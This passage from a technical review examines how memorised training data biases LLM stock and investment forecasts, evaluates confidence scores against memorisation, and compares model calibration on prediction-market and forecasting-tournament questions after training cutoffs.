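L is the strength of the model's memory, measured by LAP, and γ is the share of that memory that enters the forecast. Suppose the news justifies a rise of 1% and the stock actually rises 6%, so the surprise is 5 percentage points. With L = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the forecast is 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 5, or 1.5%. Without the memorised outcome, the forecast would be 1%, so the bias is 0.5 percentage points. If either L or γ is zero, the bias is zero.

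It follows that forecasts should be more strongly linked to outcomes where memory is stronger. For a given L, the slope in a regression of outcomes on forecasts is

slope(L) = (V_μ + γL · V_ε) / (V_μ + γ²L² · V_ε)

where V_μ and V_ε are the variances of the justified part and of the surprise. The slope is 1 when L is zero. It is above 1 when L is positive and γ is between 0 and 1, because γL is then larger than its own square. This is the reason for the interaction term, forecast × LAP. A positive coefficient on it is supposed to reveal lookahead bias.

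The January version presents a positive coefficient as equivalent to lookahead bias. The June version adds conditions, including that the slope must keep rising with L, which isn't guaranteed. If the surprise has 100 times the variance of the justified part, which is plausible for daily returns, and γ is 0.5, then the slope is 1 with no memory, 5.5 at L = 0.2 and only 2.0 at L = 1. The slope falls at high L because strong memories make the forecasts vary more, so a one-point difference in forecast corresponds to a smaller difference in return. The real forecasts are always −1, 0 or +1, so they can't grow in this way, and the equations are only a rough guide to them. Gao and colleagues suggest checking the condition by estimating the slope separately for different ranges of LAP.

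### The June results

Gao and colleagues ran the June test on the stock headlines and on earnings calls, in which managers discuss the latest quarter with analysts. Llama predicted from the opening of each call whether the company would raise or cut its capital expenditure. The outcome was capital expenditure two quarters later as a percentage of the company's assets.

| Regression coefficient (t-statistic) | Next-day return | Capital expenditure |
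|---|---|---|
| Recalled direction, with no news | 0.264 (3.53) | 0.368 (2.13) |
| Forecast, when LAP is 0 | 0.141 (7.55) | 0.534 (16.31) |
| Forecast × LAP | 0.162 (3.64) | 0.512 (2.01) |

The first row shows that recall alone predicts returns, but only weakly. An "up" recalled with certainty goes with a return 0.53 percentage points higher than a "down" recalled with certainty, while the standard deviation of the returns is 4.3 points. Kodak is an extreme case, and on most days Llama's recall gives very little information about what a stock did.

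This makes the result easier to reconcile with *AI's predictable memory in financial analysis* (Didisheim, Fraschini and Somoza, 2025), which also prompted models to recall returns without context. It found that the resulting bias was negligible for smaller models and for finer-grained data. A weak memory can be statistically detectable across 91,000 headlines even if it matters little for any single headline.

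Gao and colleagues also split the headlines at the median LAP. Recall predicted returns in the upper half (0.306, t = 3.59) but not in the lower half (−0.159, t = −0.33), which they take as a sign that the model draws on memory where LAP is high. The lower half provides only a weak contrast, however, because the direction score is close to zero for most of its headlines. This gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.48, so it is easily consistent with a true value of 0.306.

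The average LAP for the headlines is 0.414, so the interaction accounts for about 0.067, or roughly a third, of the forecast's average slope of 0.208. If LAP measured only memory, that would be the share of Llama's apparent skill that comes from memory.

For capital expenditure, the interaction coefficient barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Llama rarely gives a definite answer about a company's past investment, so the average LAP is only 0.028, and the interaction adds about 0.014 to an average slope of about 0.55.

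### What happens after the cutoff

Llama-3.3's training data end in December 2023. Its average LAP for stock returns peaked at 0.88 in 2020 and was about 0.000007 in 2024. The near-zero value in 2024 could mean that the model had memorised no returns from that year, or that it had learned to answer "unknown" to any question about a date after its cutoff.

If the interaction reflects memory, it should disappear in 2024. Gao and colleagues ran this placebo test on 7,568 headlines and found no significant interaction (t = 1.06). But LAP hardly varied that year, so the regression could not estimate the interaction precisely. The coefficient is 10,172, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −8,600 to 29,000, which is too wide to distinguish zero from the earlier estimate of 0.162.

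The effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in LAP is a more informative way to compare the two periods. Before the cutoff, this increase raises the slope of the forecast by 0.415 × 0.162, or 0.067. In 2024 it raises the slope by 0.0000057 × 10,172, or 0.058, with a standard error of about 0.054. The 2024 estimate may well be noise, but it is nearly as large as the earlier one, so the placebo provides no evidence that the effect shrank.

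A further problem with the capital-expenditure placebo is that recall also predicted investment after the cutoff (t = 2.98), which the model can't have memorised. Companies that were expanding in 2023 often kept expanding in 2024, so a model trained on text about 2023 can produce a reasonable guess for 2024. Such guesses also look better because the regression for the later period compares firms within an industry, whereas the earlier one compares each firm with itself. A model can therefore give an informed answer to a recall query without having memorised the outcome.

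The January version has the better placebo. It uses Llama-2, an older Meta model released in mid-2023, so more than a year of later headlines were available for testing. The text-familiarity score varies in any period because some headlines are more predictable than others. Gao and colleagues also standardised every variable within each period.

| Llama-2 | Headlines | Forecast × LAP | t-statistic |
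|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to September 2022 | 82,234 | 0.0120 | 3.44 |
| September 2023 to December 2024 | 9,942 | −0.0074 | −0.74 |

This time the effect disappeared. Gao and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.033 when they compare the earlier coefficient with the distribution of the later one. Allowing for the uncertainty in both coefficients, the difference has a t-statistic of about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold. This is the best evidence in either version that the interaction has to do with training data, but it comes from the measure less likely to detect memorisation.

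The forecasts did better after the cutoff than before. For Llama-3.3, the slope was 0.436 in 2024 and 0.209 in the years up to 2023, a difference of more than three standard errors. For Llama-2, the slope in standardised units was 0.084 after the cutoff and 0.049 before. Returns were only about 10% more volatile in 2024, so bigger price moves don't explain the increase. The years may differ in other ways, and the increase doesn't rule out some lookahead bias in the earlier data. But memory can't have produced any of the 2024 slope, which is three times the regression's slope of 0.141 for headlines with a LAP of zero. The 0.141 is therefore a poor estimate of how well Llama forecasts new events.

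### Heavily covered, volatile days

The regression can also produce a positive interaction even when no forecast draws on memorised outcomes. Suppose a model's forecasts are right 55% of the time on both quiet and busy days. On quiet days the stock moves 1% up or down, so the average return after a forecast of "good" is 0.55 × 1% − 0.45 × 1%, or 0.1%. On busy days it moves 3%, so the average return is 0.3% and the slope triples, although the accuracy is the same.

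If LAP is higher on days with larger moves, this will appear in the regression as lookahead bias. The June version's conditions exclude this by assuming that the size of the surprise doesn't depend on LAP. That is a strong assumption, because dramatic days generate more articles and therefore more training data, which should make the model more likely to commit to an answer. The real slope a little more than doubles between a LAP of 0 and a LAP of 1, so moves about twice as large at a LAP of 1 as at 0 would be enough to produce that increase.

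There is some evidence that models recall widely covered subjects better. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) tested four models on company finances and found that all of them recalled more about companies with a higher market value and companies that attracted more attention from small investors. Lopez-Lira and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o recalled the prices of prominent stocks best. LAP also peaked in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices swing wildly. But large companies, which get the most coverage, have less volatile share prices, so the overall bias could be smaller than these examples suggest.

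Gao and colleagues control for the firm and the date. This removes differences in average returns between firms and between days, but not differences in the slope of the forecast. They recognise that LAP might be a proxy for attention and say that the placebo helps to diagnose this, because busy days also occur after the cutoff. For the June measure, the placebo is too imprecise to help. Dividing each return by the stock's usual volatility, or recording only whether the stock rose or fell, would be more convincing. Either change would remove the false effect in the example above.

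Volatility makes price moves larger but doesn't indicate their direction. Llama's recall did predict direction, so volatility can't be the whole explanation. Llama does remember some outcomes, and it would be surprising if none of those memories affected its forecasts. But the estimate that they account for a third of the slope is doubtful.

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* avoids the problem by testing its trading agents on each event twice, once with the stock's name and the dates and once without them, so the size of the price move was the same in both runs. The events fell on both sides of each model's cutoff. The largest gain in the study came from a model that was given the stock's name and had probably been trained on the outcome. In one task, agents had to warn of a further fall after bad news. None had an AUROC above 0.58 without names, but an agent built on Google's Gemini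 reached 0.73 with names on the crash of 2020. Names can also help legitimately, since they tell a model what a company does, and a simpler Gemini agent did better with names both before and after the cutoff. The comparison therefore needs events from both periods to distinguish this legitimate help from memorisation.

### Masked names and date-limited models

The easiest way to stop a model from recalling outcomes is to remove names and dates from the prompt, but models can often work out what is missing. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of an earnings call with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. It correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. For the seven largest American technology stocks, it identified the company in more than 85% of masked calls. Obscure companies are presumably harder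 to identify.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) argues that masking also removes information that a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would use. According to Roy and colleagues, this loss can do more damage than the bias that masking is meant to remove. But Glasserman and Lin, whose work Lopez-Lira and colleagues review, found that masked headlines gave better forecasts than the originals within the training period, perhaps because a model's general impression of a company distracts it from the news. A change in accuracy after masking is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of memory.

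A model trained only on text from before a given date can't have memorised anything later. For a study of trading on news, He and colleagues trained a series of such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. Trading with these models produced Sharpe ratios comparable to that of a much larger conventional model, and they concluded that lookahead bias was modest in that setting. This is probably the most direct estimate of the bias so far, but the larger of the two types has 1.5 billion parameters, and a bigger model may memorise more.

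Nobody is likely to train a leading model this way for the sake of a test. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, point out that the cost would be prohibitive, and that much of the text such a model needs didn't exist in earlier years. They instead correct a large model's raw scores with two small ones:

corrected score = large + α · (retain − forget)

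The method uses two small models, a "forget" model trained on the later information and a "retain" model trained on the earlier information. Suppose a token has a raw score of 5 in the large model, 4 in the forget model and 1 in the retain model. With α = 1, the corrected score is 5 + (1 − 4), or 2, and the large model becomes much less likely to write that token. The method greatly reduced how often Google's Gemma 3 named company takeovers that it had memorised. It can go wrong when the small models format their answers differently from the large one. It also leaves the memories in the large model, and a test of the model's forecasts still can't show whether information has been removed or only suppressed.

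Testing a model on events after its training cutoff rules out lookahead bias, but there are often few such events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against using a few of them to check a much larger test on older data. With 100 new forecasts and an accuracy of 55%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If a model was right 60% of the time on old events, its whole advantage could come from memory, and the comparison would probably not detect it.

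## Whether confidence and memorisation carry different information

If a confidence score worked only because models are surer of outcomes they remember, it would fail on new events. Gao and colleagues checked for this by putting a confidence score and LAP into the same regression.

If confidence helps only by tracking memory, the coefficient on forecast × confidence should shrink once forecast × LAP enters the regression. It doesn't shrink, so confidence and LAP must carry different information. This argument assumes that LAP measures memory well and that any effect of memory on confidence shows up as a correlation between confidence and LAP.

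### One regression with both scores

The June 2026 version tests inner confidence, which is the probability Llama-3.3 gave to its chosen answer. The January version tests the first-token probability and stated confidence, and it uses the older LAP, which is based on text familiarity. Each arrow in the table runs from a score's coefficient when the other score is left out of the regression to its coefficient when both are included.

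| Confidence score and outcome | Forecast × confidence | Forecast × LAP |
|---|---|---|
| June: inner confidence, next-day return | 0.602 → 0.605 | 0.162 → 0.163 |
| June: inner confidence, capital expenditure | 0.318 → 0.314 | 0.512 → 0.506 |
| January: first-token probability, next-day return | 0.714 → 0.710 | 2.866 → 2.860 |
| January: stated confidence, next-day return | 4.520 → 4.442 | 2.866 → 1.772 |

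(The two versions measure LAP on different scales, so a coefficient of 2.866 in January isn't larger than one of 0.162 in June in any useful sense.)

The coefficients hardly change in the first three rows. In the last row, the coefficient for stated confidence falls by less than 2%, but the LAP coefficient falls by 38%. The January version describes the results for stated confidence as "similar" to those for the first-token probability, and concludes that LAP and confidence capture distinct components of the forecasts' performance. That conclusion is fair for the first-token probability but too strong for stated confidence, because adding stated confidence to the regression removes more than a third of the effect first attributed to LAP.

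The June version doesn't revisit whether stated confidence overlaps with LAP, so its overlap with the newer LAP is unknown. It still prompts Llama for a confidence figure but doesn't use the answer in any regression, and its claim that confidence is distinct from LAP covers only inner confidence.

### How large the overlap is

A textbook result makes it possible to estimate the overlap from the coefficients. When a second variable enters a regression, the coefficient on the first changes by an amount that depends on how closely the two are related:

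coefficient alone − coefficient in joint regression = ρ × other variable's coefficient in joint regression

Here ρ is the correlation between the two interaction terms, and all coefficients are per standard deviation. The estimates below are rough because they leave out the other terms in the regressions.

Inner confidence and LAP measure different things. In the June stock data, a one-standard-deviation rise in inner confidence adds 0.036 percentage points to the return associated with a one-step higher forecast, while the same rise in LAP adds 0.068. If inner confidence mattered only through LAP, ρ would have to be about 0.53, the ratio of the two effects, but the changes in the coefficients imply a ρ within about 0.02 of zero. For capital expenditure, ρ would have to be about 0.7, but the implied value is again about 0.02 or less.

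For stated confidence, ρ is about 0.1. This is a small overlap, and it may seem odd that it could remove 38% of anything. The reason is that stated confidence has a much larger effect than LAP, so even a small share of it is large compared with LAP's own effect:

| January, effect per standard deviation (percentage points) | Alone | With both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.330 | 0.324 |
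| LAP | 0.077 | 0.048 |

The same arithmetic shows that the stability of the stated-confidence coefficient is weak evidence. With separate effects of 0.330 and 0.077, no value of ρ could have lowered the larger one by more than a percent or two in the joint regression. The useful evidence comes from the separate effects. If stated confidence had worked only through the January LAP, its effect couldn't have been larger than LAP's, but it was more than four times as large.

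The regression can't distinguish between two possible explanations for the 38% fall in the LAP coefficient. Llama may state higher confidence when it has memorised what happened after a headline. Controlling for confidence then removes part of the lookahead bias from the coefficient, so 2.866 is the better estimate of that bias. Alternatively, some headlines may be both easy to predict as text and easy to judge as news, such as a report in standard wording that profits beat expectations. In that case, the original coefficient included an effect of clear news, and 1.772 is the better estimate.

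### Memory that LAP misses

If LAP measures memory badly, controlling for it removes only part of memory's effect, and the rest can show up in the confidence coefficient. Suppose a confidence score has a correlation of 0.5 with the model's true memory and is informative only for that reason. Adding LAP to the regression would leave the confidence coefficient at 57% of its original size if LAP captures half the variation in true memory, and at 92% if it captures a tenth. A researcher could easily mistake what remains for information unrelated to memory.

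This matters most for the January results, because text-familiarity scores like the older LAP did no better than chance in a fair test by Roy and colleagues. Roy and colleagues still cite the January regressions as showing that memorisation works through a separate mechanism from the model's confidence. The coefficients don't establish this, since two scores can also be nearly uncorrelated because one of them is mostly noise.

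The June LAP is a better control because, as Roy and colleagues point out, it avoids a circularity that undermined their own composite score. The composite combined text familiarity with the distance between a prompt's date and the model's training cutoff. When they tested whether it could identify prompts from before the cutoff, the distance feature alone achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.000, because it already contained the answer. The June LAP is calculated only from the model's reply to a recall query, without the cutoff date.

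Measurement error also can't fully explain the June results. The confidence coefficient didn't fall at all in the June stock data, whereas in the example above it fell by at least 8% even when LAP was a very poor measure of memory. Under these assumptions, memory could be the whole explanation only if LAP carried almost no information about it. But LAP is more informative than that, since the same recall query also gives a direction that predicts returns.

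But a headline can prompt the model to recall outcomes that the recall query misses. If these memories raise the probability of the chosen answer but are only weakly correlated with LAP, the joint regression will attribute their effect to confidence.

### Memories that contradict the news

The joint regression would have a problem even if LAP measured memory perfectly, because LAP doesn't distinguish remembered rises from remembered falls, and the two may affect confidence differently.

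In an invented example, all the headlines sound like good news. Llama gives "good" a probability of 0.90 when it has not memorised the outcome. The probability is 0.99 when it has memorised that the shares rose, which agrees with the headline, and 0.81 when it has memorised that they fell, which conflicts with it. If memorised rises and falls are equally common, the average probability is 0.90 with or without memorisation, so confidence is uncorrelated with LAP.

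In this example, confidence still separates right forecasts from wrong ones, but entirely because of memory. Confidence is high for the remembered rises and low for the remembered falls. Adding forecast × LAP to the regression would leave the coefficient on forecast × confidence unchanged, as happened in June. So the premise that the coefficient would shrink is not generally true.

It would be better to test whether confidence is more informative when LAP is high. That requires either a regression that includes the product forecast × confidence × LAP, or separate regressions for headlines with high and low LAP. In the January version, Gao and colleagues already use a three-way product for company size. Llama's forecasts seemed to work better for small firms, and the coefficient on forecast × size × LAP was strongly positive (t = 3.53), so the small-firm advantage was concentrated in headlines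 with familiar text. They could run the same regression with confidence in place of size, but they don't in either version.

Extreme probabilities make the problem worse. In the June data, three-quarters of the headlines have an inner confidence of about 0.999 or more, so memorisation that raised a probability from 0.999 to 0.99999 would have almost no effect on the regression.

### The same kind of number from two prompts

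The June LAP is calculated from first-token probabilities, which come from the same network as inner confidence but from a prompt with no headline. Whether a first-token probability mostly reflects confidence or memory therefore depends on the prompt.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how closely such a probability can follow memory when the model has no other information. They asked GPT-4o, at temperature zero, for the daily returns of eleven major stock indices on dates between 2018 and 2023. They gave it no news or other context and told it to reply with only a number. They divided each reply's error by the index's daily volatility to make errors comparable across indices, then sorted the replies into groups of 4% of the sample each.

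Inner confidence averaged more than 0.45 in the groups with almost exact answers and about 0.25 in the groups with less accurate ones. The average changed abruptly between the two and was fairly stable on either side. Apparently GPT-4o had either memorised the figure or not, and its token probabilities were higher when it had. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that unusually high inner confidence can help diagnose lookahead bias.

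The confidence formula suits a choice between A and B better than it suits this task. A return such as 0.37 can take several tokens, so the formula multiplies the token probabilities and takes the distance of the product from one half. A number with a probability of 0.95 scores 0.45, but so does a number with a probability of 0.05. Some guesses with very low probability must therefore have counted as confident, which probably made the difference between good and bad recall look smaller than it was.

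A score high enough to suggest memorisation on the index task doesn't suggest it on the news task. When GPT-4o classified news under the altered prompts about analysts, its average inner confidence was about 0.48, higher than the 0.45 that marked good recall of index returns. Clear wording alone can produce a high score, so this average doesn't show that GPT-4o remembered the outcomes of nearly all the news items, some of which came from after its training cutoff.

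The two research teams therefore disagree less than they seem to. One team found that token probabilities rise with memory when the prompt contains no news, while the other found no relation between them when it does. The index experiment is best seen as support for the recall query behind the June LAP, and it doesn't show that confidence in a news forecast depends on memory.

### Confidence before and after the cutoff

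If memory made a model more confident about news, its confidence should fall when the news is too recent for it to have seen the outcome. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's average inner confidence on news from the year before its October 2023 cutoff and the year after. It was slightly higher after the cutoff, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pattern was similar for the tenth of firms with the most news coverage and the tenth with the highest market value, the firms GPT-4o is most likely to have read about.

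Llama-3.3 gives much the same result, with the collapse of LAP for comparison:

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stock headlines: average LAP | 0.414 | 0.000007 |
| Stock headlines: average inner confidence | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Capital expenditure: average LAP | 0.028 | 0.0000002 |
| Capital expenditure: average inner confidence | 0.910 | 0.920 |

These averages make it unlikely that memory raises confidence in general, but they are a poor test for subtler effects. Inner confidence can't exceed 1, so the average for the stock headlines could rise by at most 0.014. If memory raised one headline in ten from the average to complete certainty, the overall average would rise by only 0.0014, about two standard errors of the 2024 average even if every headline were independent. The news also differs between years, and GPT-4o's scores were lower on days with more news, so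 such differences could easily hide a small effect of memory.

An average would also hide the pattern in the good-news example, where memories that agree with the headline and memories that contradict it cancel out. The spread of the scores would still show it, because the spread should narrow after the cutoff, when there are no memories to push probabilities up or down. For the stock headlines, the standard deviation of inner confidence was 0.059 both before and after the cutoff. The 10th percentile hardly changed either, going from 0.987 to 0.989. This is better evidence than the averages that memory had little influence on inner confidence, although it can't reveal changes among probabilities that are all very close to 1.

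Chen and colleagues take the stable averages as a sign that the risk of lookahead bias is low for daily news about individual stocks. But if memory doesn't affect confidence on news, confidence would look the same before and after the cutoff even if the forecasts relied heavily on recall. The index experiment doesn't establish that memory raises confidence on news. Their conclusion may still be right, but it needs other support, such as the similar Sharpe ratios of models trained only on earlier text.

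### What confidence does when memory is impossible

All the joint regressions use data from before the cutoff, where memorised outcomes could always explain why confidence separates right forecasts from wrong ones. If confidence still separates them after the cutoff, something other than memorised outcomes must be responsible, so no joint regression is needed there.

GPT-4o's results provide evidence that first-token probability carries information beyond memorisation. In a sample that begins at the cutoff, the model's accuracy rose from 51% for the least confident fifth of news items to 64.7% for the most confident fifth. In the trading test, restricting the strategy to news with high inner confidence raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.78 in the year before the cutoff and by 0.91 afterwards. If the score had worked mainly by flagging remembered outcomes, the gain should have shrunk after the cutoff.

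This answers the objections about LAP because it doesn't use LAP. It shows that inner confidence has a source of information other than memory, though memory may still have contributed to it in the older data. It also concerns a different model from the one in the joint regressions. Gao and colleagues have Llama's inner confidence for 7,568 headlines from 2024, but they leave it out of their regressions for that year. Including it would probably not settle much, because the standard error of the forecast's own coefficient is about four times as large in 2024 as in the earlier data. If the same increase applies to forecast × confidence, its standard error would be about 0.85, too large to detect a true effect of 0.6.

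There is no comparable GPT-4o result for stated confidence. The closest is the trading test after the training cutoff. Filtering by stated confidence brought no clear improvement there, although trades on the news with the lowest stated confidence did earn less when the confidence thresholds were fixed in advance. The very strong relationship between stated confidence and returns comes only from Llama on old headlines, where stated confidence also overlaps with LAP.

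The missing regression would be worth running here, because the effect of stated confidence is so large that 2024 alone might be enough to test it. With a standard error four times the earlier one, a coefficient that stayed near 4.5 would be almost three standard errors from zero. A coefficient near zero would suggest that much of the earlier relationship came from memory.

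## How well calibrated models are on events after their training cutoff

GPT-4o's first-token probabilities still helped to rank its forecasts of events after its training cutoff, but they were far too high to take literally. Using such a number as a probability, for example to price a bet, requires calibration as well as ranking.

Most studies of calibration on new events instead examine the probability that a model states for the event itself. Many take their questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, if a contract pays 100 cents when an event happens and trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of 30%. Markets therefore provide both a clear outcome and a probability to compare with the model's.

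### Models without search

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All the questions resolved after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five. Without a search tool, each model had to reason, answer yes or no, and then rate its confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was yes.

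Nel found that all five models were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.120 to 0.395. About 40% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always answered 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with 0.227.

Most of these scores are probably too harsh, because several models seem to have misread the instruction. The number was supposed to be the probability of "yes", so a model that is 90% sure of a "no" should write 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but wrote a number below 50 only once, so it was almost certainly giving its confidence in its own answer. If it wrote 90 after a correct "no", the scoring counted this as a 90% forecast of "yes", with a squared error of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

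| Model | ECE | Brier score | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.227 | 191 | 177 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 0.339 | 204 | 42 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 0.346 | 228 | 117 | 16.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 0.347 | 211 | 70 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 0.433 | 231 | 1 | 14.8 |

The last column largely avoids the problem by counting a 10 as 90% confidence in "no", so it doesn't matter which answer a number above 50 refers to. By this measure, the models are still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 is no longer an outlier. That removes most of the support for Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning had damaged its calibration.

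Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, so its ECE is the most believable of the five. Its forecasts were too extreme at both ends of the scale. Seven of the 36 events it gave less than a 10% chance happened, and six of the 20 it gave more than a 90% chance didn't. Part of its ECE of 0.120 is luck, because in a bin of thirty questions the share of events that happen will rarely equal the average forecast, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with Opus 4.5's spread of forecasts would have an average ECE of about 0.06.

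A larger test by Dai and colleagues is less affected by chance. It covers 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training cutoff. The researchers prompted each model to state a probability. They also had the open-weight models write a rationale and then answer "Yes" or "No", and divided the token probability of "Yes" by the combined token probability of "Yes" and "No".

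| Forecaster | ECE, stated forecast | ECE, token probability | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.104 | – | 0.723 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.265 | 0.655 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.661 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.633 | 0.619 |
| Human crowd | 0.055 | – | 0.958 | – |

Measured by AUROC, the token probability separated events that happened from events that didn't about as well as the stated forecast did, but in the two larger open-weight models its calibration error was more than twice as large. The stated forecasts were overconfident too. Dai and colleagues think the token probabilities are overconfident partly because the model writes a rationale first, and after arguing for one answer it tends to give that answer a probability close to 1. The token probability of a one-word answer without a rationale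 might therefore be better calibrated, though they don't test this.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on far more questions, 3,000 from Polymarket, again without search. On the roughly 1,500 that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering with the overall frequency would have scored about 0.216. Of two older Qwen models, the larger scored 0.210, not clearly better than that baseline, and the smaller scored 0.234, which is worse.

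Of the four Claude models in the study, only Opus 4.1, with a training cutoff of March 2025, could not have seen any of the outcomes in training. The study treats events after June 2025 as new to all four models, but it lists cutoffs of July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 for the other three, so they may have seen some outcomes. That should have given them an advantage, but none of these newer models clearly beat Opus 4.1 when forecasting from memory alone, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse, by 0.009.

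One benchmark takes its confidence figures from token probabilities, but its scores don't measure calibration in the usual sense. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, tested small, mostly old models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, on Metaculus questions from after each model's cutoff. The models had no search tool. On yes-or-no questions their "Brier scores" ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, which looks dreadful next to the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. However, the formula compares the model's confidence with a target derived from the human crowd's forecast, not with the outcome:

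target = σ((ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2)

Here P is the probability the crowd gave to the outcome that occurred, and σ is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^−x). If the crowd was certain and right, P is 1 and the target is σ(1), or 0.73. A model that was also certain and right gets a penalty of 0.07, and would have scored better with lower confidence. The scores therefore can't show whether these models were overconfident about events, and they can't be compared with any other Brier score here. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy is a poor guide to their measure. GPT-2 XL and an OLMo model had almost the same accuracy (0.67 and 0.65) but scores of 0.45 and 0.38.

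### Why a good Brier score can hide poor calibration

The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell events apart. A formula that Li and colleagues take from the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

An analyst first groups questions with the same forecast. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's forecast and the share of its events that happened, so a low value means good calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, b. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which doesn't depend on the forecasts.

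Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to fifty events that all happen and 20% to fifty others, none of which happen. Uncertainty and resolution are both 0.25, and reliability is 0.2², or 0.04. The Brier score is 0.04, which is very good, even though every forecast is 20 points from the truth. A forecaster who says 50% for each of the same events is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25.

Real forecasts also show, though less starkly, that a better-calibrated forecaster can have a worse Brier score. In the test by Dai and colleagues, the human crowd had a Brier score of 0.061 and an ECE of 0.055. After Platt scaling, Claude Sonnet 4 had a much worse Brier score, 0.129, but a better ECE, 0.034. The crowd was far better at telling which events would happen, which outweighed its slightly worse calibration.

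A model that is worse at ranking events by likelihood can still get the better score. A one-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on past questions scored 0.140 using only the question text, while Sonnet 4's uncorrected forecasts scored 0.146 (lower is better). Sonnet 4 was much better at ranking events, with an AUROC of 0.723 against 0.650, but its overconfidence outweighed that advantage.

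A Brier score limits how miscalibrated forecasts can be. Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so reliability, the part of the score that measures miscalibration, can't exceed the Brier score itself. But the limit is loose, since a score of 0.10 would still allow a typical gap of 0.32 between forecasts and observed frequencies.

### Systems with search and averaging

Most serious forecasting systems look up recent news and combine several forecasts, so results for models without these aids understate what language models can do. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) measured the effect of search in *TimeSeek* by having ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, once with web search and once without. The markets resolved after October 2025, and the models did not see the market price.

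The study scores each model by 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score), so zero means a tie with the market. Search improved this score for all ten models, by between 0.14 and 0.59, but none beat the market overall. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest at −0.068, meaning its Brier score was 6.8% higher (worse) than the market's. The other nine scored between −0.21 and −0.62. Averaging Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts with Kimi-k2.5's raised the score to −0.041.

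With search, Opus 4.5 beat the market just after opening (+0.167) and lost to it just before closing (−0.829). The late figure exaggerates the gap because the outcome is often nearly settled by then and the market's Brier score is small, so a small absolute difference makes a large ratio. On political questions, GPT-5.2 did worse with search (−0.484) than without it (−0.005, nearly tied with the market). Lee and colleagues give no margins of error for these subgroups, and each category has only thirty markets.

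Averaging on its own improves calibration modestly. When Dai and colleagues asked each open-weight model for ten forecasts and averaged them, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.119 to 0.099 for Llama-3.3-70B, from 0.111 to 0.097 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.164 to 0.148 for Qwen3-8B.

The best comparison with people comes from live tournaments, where neither side can know the outcome. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the FutureEval series, in which bots compete with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

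Wilson's earlier *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the scoring formula. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is 0.3%.

These are teams of elaborate systems, and each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. When Pros and bots were ranked individually in the summer, Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by 12.08 points, so combining forecasts this way only works if the bots in the team are good.

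The other large comparison is ForecastBench, which ranks AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) found in July that several systems were statistically tied with the superforecasters, including entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The systems could use search, fine-tuning and averaging. The human baseline is less reliable than FutureEval's because the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from those.

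Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the leaderboard, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. *Not So Fast* (Good Judgment, 2026) objects that the top systems may mostly be repeating prices, citing a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is a good one. It is especially important for calibration, because a system that copies a well-calibrated price will be well calibrated even if it cannot estimate the uncertainty itself.

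### Whether calibration improved along with accuracy

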